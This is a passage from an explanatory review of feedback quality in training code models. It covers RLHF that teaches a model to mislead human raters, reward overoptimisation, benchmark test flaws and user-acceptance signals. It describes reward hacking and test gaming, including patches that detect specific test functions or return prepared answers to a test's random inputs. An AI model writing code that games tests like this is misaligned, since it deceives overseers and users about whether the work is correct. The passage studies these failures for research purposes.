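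Majority votes help most when few raters share a blind spot. If 30% of raters would accept a certain kind of faulty program, a majority of three independent raters accepts it about 22% of the time. If 80% would accept it, the majority does so about 90% of the time. In the arithmetic experiments, policies exploited consistent errors more readily than occasional ones, so voting could make a widespread blind spot more harmful even as it reduces rarer mistakes.

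In RLHF, even random mistakes can become systematic before they reach the policy. In Wu's reward models, for example, label flips strengthened the link between length and score.

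## What does a code model learn when its raters can be misled?

If a reward doesn't penalize the faults that raters miss, a code model can learn to win approval without getting better at programming. Wen and colleagues tested this by having ten students judge programs that a model wrote before and after training. They also measured how the raters' accuracy changed, whereas most experiments with faulty rewards measure only the model.

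### More approval without more correct programs

Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on solutions to 2,148 problems from APPS, the collection of hard programming problems that also supplied their tests. They then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that programs from the starting model passed most often.

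This reward used only the two easiest tests, to imitate raters who run only a few simple ones. It never rejected a correct program, since a program that passes every test also passes those two. Its errors were all false positives, and they were systematic, because it accepted every wrong program that passed both tests. Writing wrong programs didn't increase the policy's reward, but neither did fixing faults that the two tests missed.

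The researchers hired 20 students, watched each judge ten practice programs, and kept ten of the students after removing those who seemed to be using ChatGPT or who wrote careless tests. The pay gave the students good reason to be careful, since a right verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and none of them judged the same problem twice.

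| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that raters approved | – | – | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.4 points |
| Wrong programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds | +18 seconds |

The share of correct programs barely changed. If it didn't change at all, nearly all the additional approvals went to incorrect programs, because approving more correct ones would have reduced the raters' errors. The false positive rates come only from problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't depend on one version having solved more problems.

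The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, with more variety. Most of the increase in wrong approvals came at 75% confidence rather than 100%, so the raters still had some doubt.

### How the programs changed

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. The raters wrote their tests after training ended, so the model can't have learned those specific tests. It had learned to write programs that work on simple inputs, which was enough to pass most of the checks people thought of.

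The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branches and nested loops. In one case, the starting model's program was clear enough that a rater noticed a missing condition without running a test. The trained model's program for the same problem was so tangled that the rater resorted to testing, and it passed all three of the rater's tests. It passed only 32.6% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.1% for the starting model's program.

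Raters often start by looking for code that might fail on edge cases. In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, and each person has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program must decide whether the clerk, who starts with no money, can give everyone change. The starting model's program checked the notes of the previous two people without making sure that two people were ahead, and the rater easily spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five of the rater's tests.

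All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. When training removes the faults that the reward detects, the faults it misses remain, and here the raters missed many of those too.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their technique did little better than guessing. The same technique had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

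### Was the weak reward to blame?

Training might make programs more convincing whatever the reward is. To check, Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward for passing all the tests, and had raters judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward, and the raters' confidence matched their accuracy better. This is good evidence that the gaps in the two-test reward caused most of the harm.

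The strongest criticism of the study concerns its software. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and reran part of its other half, in which a model answered questions about long stories. They found that the training software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions no longer had a clear answer. The reward model received none of the story text. When they used the full stories, a newer model and prompts to reason before answering, accuracy rose to over 70%, and training no longer raised reward while lowering accuracy.

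The critics didn't retrain the code model or repeat any of the human judgements, but they found that the training software cut short the text of roughly a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens (words or fragments of words). A model under that limit might learn to write dense code so that its programs fit, which could explain some of the loss of readability. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replied there that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that it had meant the rewards to be flawed.

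If the control run used the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits can't explain why the two-test reward misled raters so much more than the full tests did, though they may have made the effect larger. The story results are much weaker evidence and shouldn't count as a second confirmation of the programming result.

The reward wasn't learned from ratings of code, a limitation that no bug fix would remove. The researchers wrote a rule that imitated how raters check programs, so from the start the reward missed the same kinds of error as the raters. A reward model trained on the students' verdicts would have to predict them from the text of each program, without running it. It might learn to penalise tangled code if the students disliked it, or it might learn to favour something unrelated, such as comments. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward misses the same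 kinds of error as its raters, but not how often a learned reward model would do so.

The sample was also small. Nine of the ten raters made more errors after training, but the average increase had a p-value of 0.049, so one different rater could have moved it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The false positive rates come from about 100 problems, so each could easily be off by ten percentage points. The raters also judged only one model trained with the two-test reward, and another training run might have produced different behavior.

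### Would a stronger model do the same?

The programming experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is very weak by current standards, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a stronger model and human raters. The available evidence is indirect. When Chandna and colleagues switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and improved the prompts, the model stopped losing accuracy as its reward rose, even though the stories were still cut short. Either change could be the reason, since they made both together.

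Models can also mislead people outside the laboratory. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. This example involves flattery in a chat, however, which is quite different from a hidden bug.

Greater ability could make the problem better or worse. A stronger model solves more problems, so it produces fewer wrong programs that raters could mistake for correct ones. On easy problems, the two-test reward might do no harm, because the simplest way to pass two tests is often to write a correct program. On problems near the limit of the model's ability, the faults that survive training would probably be harder to find than those in the cinema program. The false positive rate could then rise even as the total number of wrong programs fell.

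### Why the gap widens with more training

Over-optimisation occurs when training continues to raise the proxy reward after the true reward has stopped rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimised a policy to give answers that the smaller models scored highly.

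They measured how hard they had pushed by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained policy gives every answer the same probability as the starting model and grows as the two drift apart. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n method, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

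Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 6 programs gives a true reward of 0.75, and the best of about 150 gives 1, the peak. The best of about 22,000 gives 0.75 again, although the reward model scores it highest of the three. A developer who saw only the scores would think the extra searching had helped.

Part of the gap comes from selection. Suppose a reward model's score is a program's true quality plus a random error, both are normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality. On average, 80% of any advantage in score is real. A program that scores 1 point above average is really 0.8 points better, and one that scores 5 points above is 4 points better. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1 because very high scores tend to include large positive errors. But true quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error alone can't produce the downturn.

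Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the downturn comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training pairs. If longer answers were better in the pairs, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and the policy will keep making answers longer after the extra length stops helping. For code, if raters preferred programs with more error handling, the reward model could learn to score error handling highly, and the policy could end up writing programs that catch every error and hide failures the user needs to know about. The reward model was not trained on any such programs, so it has not learned to score them low.

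Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and true rewards was nearly the same for both. This is slightly reassuring about stronger models, but the researchers tested only two sizes and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

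In their tests, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the trade-off between drift and true reward. They caution that this could depend on their settings.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

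Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of feedback allows a developer to push. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, more training soon stops helping, and the permitted drift should grow only with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. In the simplest case, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would only double the permitted drift. The researchers tested this relationship with newer models on requests that included code, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well even when random noise changed a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

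All these measurements leave out the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work, a large reward model supplied the labels, which were correct by definition, so the only gap was between the labels and what a smaller reward model learned from them. They say their results don't capture the gap between labels and what people want, such as when raters choose an answer that only looks right. More comparisons narrow the gap they measured, but not the gap between labels and what people want.

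Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers. This works only if people can still judge those answers. Chandna and colleagues found that the fine-tuned code model was 35% accurate before PPO. If about 35% of the programs were right both before and after training, the raters' Youden's J fell from roughly 0.35 to less than 0.15. A second round of labels from the same people would have carried less than half the signal of the first.

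### Training on the clearest scores

Some of a reward model's scores are more reliable than others, so a developer can try to train mainly on the reliable ones. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a code model write ten programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems. They grouped programs with similar scores, calculated what share of each group was correct, and repeated this ten times. High and low scores predicted correctness consistently, but middling scores were much less reliable.

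Some of that difference is sampling noise. If each of 50 programs has a 50% chance of being right, the share that is right typically varies by about seven percentage points from sample to sample. If each has a 95% chance, the share varies by about three. Even a reward model whose scores were perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore look less consistent in the middle of its range.

The method, policy filtration, has the policy write several programs for each problem, ranks them by score, and chooses which to use in PPO. One version gives half the weight to the top program and half to the bottom one. Another gives half the weight to the top program and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A third uses only the top program. The table shows the percentage of problems each trained model solved on its first attempt.

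| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one program per problem | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several programs, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Top program only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Top and bottom programs | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
| Top program and a spread of others | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |

Using only the top program worked badly, probably because the policy also needs poor programs to learn what to avoid. The other two filters did best, but much of their advantage over ordinary PPO came from having the policy write several programs per problem. The filter that scored best on HumanEval solved only about three to five more problems on each benchmark than the unfiltered version that also wrote several programs per problem. The researchers also reported each method's best result from five rounds of training,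 which makes small differences less convincing.

The benefit for code disappeared in a larger test. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a different model on many kinds of task and tested it on 3,933 coding items. Filtering didn't significantly change its accuracy on these (−0.2 points with one attempt and +0.1 with five), although it improved logic by more than two points. Filtering may still help with a particular reward model, but it doesn't reliably improve coding accuracy.

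The filter also can't correct a blind spot that the raters share. If they never try an empty list, a reward model trained on their feedback may give a very high score to the averaging program that crashes on one. The filter would treat that score as one of the most reliable and give the program half the weight.

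## Do automated tests remove the need for good human feedback?

Automated tests can replace much of the routine checking that raters do. But somebody still has to decide what a correct program should do, and some of what people want from code is hard to test.

Gupta and Joshi point out that automated tests take little compute and need no human labels, and that many researchers assume a policy can't easily game them. Tests can also supply the huge number of verdicts that reinforcement learning needs. In a small experiment described below, five training runs assigned rewards to about 32,000 programs. The students in Wen and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each program. At that pace, one person would need 4,800 hours to check all 32,000, or more than two years of full-time work.

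Tests are also consistent. A suite checks the last program of the day as thoroughly as the first, and running it twice on the same program normally gives the same result. If someone discovers that the averaging function crashes on an empty list, one new test will catch that fault in every later program, even if most raters would have overlooked it.

### Someone has to choose the tests

Before writing that test, someone has to decide that an empty list should give zero. Another programmer might prefer an error, because zero could be mistaken for a real average. A test that requires zero will always reject this programmer's version, even if it is sensible. If the suite has no test for empty lists, it will always accept the version that crashes. Both errors are systematic, unlike the random reversals that researchers add in noise experiments.

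A July 2026 experiment included in Gupta and Joshi's review measured how much such gaps hurt training. The researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on 250 short Python problems from the public MBPP collection. In five runs, the model earned a reward when its programs passed MBPP's original tests. In five others, the programs had to pass a much larger set of extra tests written for the same problems. The five runs of each kind used different random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

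Training reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests, but some of that reward went to incorrect programs. About 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. The researcher examined all 2,821 of these apparent false positives and found that 47.6% were actually wrong, or about 4% of all rewarded programs.

In the remaining cases, the program wasn't clearly at fault. The extra tests were designed to expose another suite's mistakes, but they had many of their own. Some rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or required a convention that wasn't in the problem statement. The first estimate of the share of programs that were wrong was 68.8%, and it fell as the researcher found more of these defects.

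The undeserved rewards made almost no difference to the models' later performance. On 292 new problems, scored with extra tests, the models trained with the larger test set did only 0.2 points better. The plausible range for the difference went up to 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit the researcher had set in advance. However, training raised scores by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit.

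One reason for the small effect is that the model didn't learn to produce more false positives as training went on. It was already writing the same kinds of wrong program before training, and the original tests failed to catch them. Correct programs usually earned rewards alongside them. Among groups where at least one program passed the original tests, only about 12% had no program that passed both the original and the extra tests, so training rewarded only false positives in those groups.

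The false positives were also concentrated in a minority of problems. Before training, the researcher had the model write 16 programs for each problem and ran both sets of tests on them. This exposed gaps in the original tests for 77 problems. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs for those problems were false positives, compared with 2% for the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of all the false positives. The check takes little effort for anyone who already has a better set of tests, but someone has to write those first.

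Two other small models gave similar results during training, with 45% and 63% of their false positives actually wrong. Further runs of 800 steps showed no increase in false positives, but the evidence was weak for one of the two models because a rise of four points would probably have gone unnoticed.

These results suggest that weak tests do limited harm to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on short problems in short runs. They don't show that weak tests are safe in general, because a larger model or a longer run has more chances to find a trick that the tests reward. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward did more harm, but their model was larger, their problems were harder, and two easy tests probably miss more bugs than MBPP's original tests do.

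### How easily can a wrong answer pass?

Professional programmers mostly change existing software, and tests for these changes have to cover much more than tests for a short function do. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a report of a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. The tests come from the human change that originally fixed the problem, and the model doesn't see them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged sound.

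Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models attack 49 of these tasks by trying to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. The models read the problem report, the tests and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the original human fix. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the human fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if their behaviour differed.

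| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differed on an input from the problem report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that behaves differently on some unrelated input may be a good alternative. Some of the attacks were blatant. One patch switched off its changes only when it detected one of two particular test functions running, and another set a security option only for the exact file names in the test.

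The first version of Rajan's audit reported 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi's review quotes a similar figure from it. That figure counted 14 tasks, but three of them had accepted only the correct fix, which the attacking model had submitted as an exploit. The revised figures are still rough because the 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects.

The results depend heavily on the attacker, so a suite that resists one model may fail against another. This is another reason to be cautious about the experiment with small models. But a policy in training isn't told to cheat and normally can't read the tests, so these rates measure what the tests permit more than what training will produce.

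To find a more natural rate, Rajan examined patches already used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The model's developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that weren't identical to the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case in the problem report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and the remaining differences to be harmless or unclear. A second AI reviewer was stricter, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one of the two. No person checked these verdicts. In a newer collection from NVIDIA, the rate was 2.3%.

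Most of the wrong patches in the NVIDIA data were incomplete fixes or broke something else, but the older collection included some that looked tailored to the tests. One recognised the random numbers a test would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. Training on that patch could teach a model something much worse than an ordinary bug, even if such patches are rare.

AI models can write additional tests, but these need checking too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Developers can discard these automatically by running each test on a known correct answer, but some of the remaining tests are too weak. Rajan could check the effect of 42 tests that passed this filter and that an AI judge approved, and 16 of them accepted the wrong patch they were supposed to block.

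### How people screened SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks that Rajan sampled from had already been through an unusually careful human review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original tests often rejected correct patches. In one task, a user reported that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, had no effect. The test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see. Some tests also failed regardless of the patch because their software environment was hard to set up reliably.

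OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python and had them review 1,699 tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test and train the recruits. Three people then reviewed each task separately. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: whether the problem report was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use.

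To combine the three labels, OpenAI took the most severe, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. Suppose each reviewer misses a real fault 40% of the time and wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would let through 35% of the faulty tasks, while OpenAI's rule would let through only 6%. But OpenAI's rule would also discard 27% of the sound tasks, compared with about 3% under a majority vote. OpenAI could accept that loss because it had far more tasks than it needed.

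The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose the final 500 from the remaining 540 or so.

The reviewers mainly screened for tests that were too strict. They could mention tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-text comment about other problems, so it is not very surprising that Rajan found weak tests among the approved tasks.

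They also missed many of the faults they were looking for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report, so a valid patch that used another name failed immediately.
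- In 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the report didn't mention. One human change had fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and three people had approved every one. Their mistakes were probably not independent. A function name can seem natural to anyone who has just read it in the test, so all three reviewers might easily miss that the model would have to guess it. The model's repeated failures gave the second group a good reason to look harder.

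Unfair tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible with the information given. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered the name of a required parameter from the project's release notes. Training with that test as a reward would favour models that had already seen the answer over those that wrote a sensible fix of their own.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers reviewed these tasks, and so did a separate group of engineers, with five engineers per task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found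 249. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the full set, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and traced the overly strict tests to their original purpose. Developers had written them to confirm that one particular change worked, after discussing how to make it, and didn't need them to accept every other reasonable solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories, and a test can't distinguish a copied solution from an original one.

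People have since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a wrong patch. In one, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two that appeared in the tests. Careful human work improves tests, but these results suggest that one round isn't enough.

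### What passing tests leaves out

A program can pass a perfect set of tests for its behaviour and still be one that nobody wants to maintain. A patch can work but duplicate a function the project already has, or be so tangled that the next change takes twice as long. Developers can test some style rules automatically, such as maximum line length, but it is much harder to write a test for whether code is clear or fits the project's design.

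METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked how much this matters in practice. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from scikit-learn and two other projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them the patches had passed an automated check. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

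METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the results for the AI patches. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, METR counted this as 50% of the human standard.

After this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the share of tasks solved was 24 percentage points lower based on maintainers' decisions than based on test results. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

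The adjustment changes the results a lot, but it is based on only 47 human patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so an AI acceptance rate of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% of the human rate. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers may also have had good reasons to reject some of the human patches, since a project's standards can change over several years. They lacked the automatic checks they normally use, which may have made them more cautious. But they may have accepted some of the old patches because they recognised them. The 32% rejection rate is therefore only an approximate measure of the maintainers' inconsistency.

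Much of that inconsistency seems to concern the final details. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches, including many they rejected, as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. But when METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the AI models still scored only about half as well with maintainers as with the tests, so fussiness over small details can't explain the whole gap.

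Not all the rejections were about style. Some patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code despite passing the tests, so better tests could have caught them. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the improvement came from patches that now worked but still weren't good enough to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, which suggests that models can learn what maintainers want even if tests don't measure it.

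The models in METR's study had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. An unfair test can also reject a patch that is wrong for other reasons, and METR's sample was too small to show how often good patches fail the tests.

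A developer could add maintainers' verdicts to the reward to cover what the tests leave out, but would then also be training the model on the maintainers' inconsistency. If maintainers judged only readability and fit with the codebase, and tests checked behaviour, maintainers would at least not spend time on faults that tests can find. Some of their remaining disagreements would be differences of taste.

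## Are users' clicks and accepted suggestions reliable feedback?

Maintainers' reviews are slow and expensive, but the users of coding tools judge code all day as part of their work. They accept a suggestion or type over it, keep code or delete it, complain, and sometimes vote for one of two answers. Companies can easily record these actions, but the records are much weaker evidence of whether the code was good.

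### From a keypress to a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on users' keypresses. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, who gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

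0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The company chose that threshold, which means one accepted suggestion makes up for three unwanted interruptions.

Cursor releases a new version of its model, collects users' reactions and updates the model again, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users benefited from having fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, but the figures don't show that the accepted code got better. Cursor is also reporting on its own product.

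A rejection needs a definition too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer took 12 seconds to check a long suggestion before accepting it, the software would record a rejection.

### Accepting a suggestion in order to edit it

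Suppose the tool suggests a one-line averaging function that crashes on an empty list. The programmer notices the fault but presses Tab to accept it anyway, because adding the missing check is quicker than typing the whole function. The tool logs an acceptance, which earns the same reward as a correct function that the programmer left unchanged.

Programmers often accept code before deciding whether it is right. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete a task with GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, then watch a recording and label what they had been doing at each moment. The programmers had accepted a suggestion before checking it 61 times. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, because Copilot showed suggestions in grey. Others were waiting for the rest of the code, because Copilot often suggested one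 line at a time. In one example, a suggested line called a function that Copilot hadn't written yet, so nobody could have judged the line when it appeared. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same 21 programmers, tested how far acceptance depends on the suggestion itself. A model trained on the code, the suggestion and the recorded session correctly predicted whether programmers accepted a suggestion 61.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the model also had the programmer's own label for what they were doing, such as waiting for a suggestion or thinking about something else. Coding tools don't normally have that information, so they can easily treat a suggestion as bad when the programmer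 was only distracted.

The main data in that study came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 Copilot suggestions in two weeks and accepted about one in five. The researchers trained a model on these decisions to predict acceptance, then tested how well its predictions would work as a reward. They took correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and found which length had the highest predicted acceptance. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest. But when the prompt already included some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring suggestion for more than 60 problems stopped within the first fifth of the remaining text. For at least 40 problems, it was a single word or symbol.

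Cursor's simplified reward can favor fragments over longer suggestions. If users accept a three-line suggestion 60% of the time, it earns 0.35 on average. If the tool offers the same lines one by one and users accept each 90% of the time, each line earns 0.65, for a total of 1.95. Jain says Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should weaken this incentive. The HumanEval result may also be partly due to the model having learned only from Copilot's suggestions, many of which may have been short.

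A tool can also raise its acceptance rate without improving its suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues designed a filter that hides suggestions users will probably reject. In one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, 91.3% of which users had rejected. This would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6% but expect that to be an overestimate.) But the filter would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that users had accepted. They warn that acceptance stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, for example if the programmer took the idea and wrote a different version.

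### What programmers accepted and what saved them time

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared preferences with productivity directly. They gave 243 people, 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and the rest used autocomplete or a chat assistant powered by one of seven models. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The table combines the times for autocomplete and chat, and leaves out GPT-4o, which was available only as a chat assistant.

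| Model family | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by how often people accepted their suggestions would have picked the smaller one, which saved no time. Acceptance did match how helpful participants said the models were. Many complained that the larger CodeLlama's suggestions ignored the surrounding code or used the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies.

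The evidence for this mismatch is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time saved with the larger one compared with no AI (p = 0.12). The evidence is stronger for their chat versions. People using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those using the smaller one, with a plausible range of 2.8% to 38.7%, although they copied from its replies no more often. GPT-3.5 did best on both preference and time, so the two measures don't always conflict. None of the models significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

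The researchers also checked whether each accepted suggestion remained unchanged in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained unchanged more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. This pattern matches the time savings much better than acceptance rates do.

### Code that people keep

Measuring how much accepted code survives helps when a programmer accepts a function in order to edit it. Newer evidence concerns agents, which can read files, run commands and change many parts of a project before the user replies. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Users left out about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest, typically after the user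 had objected.

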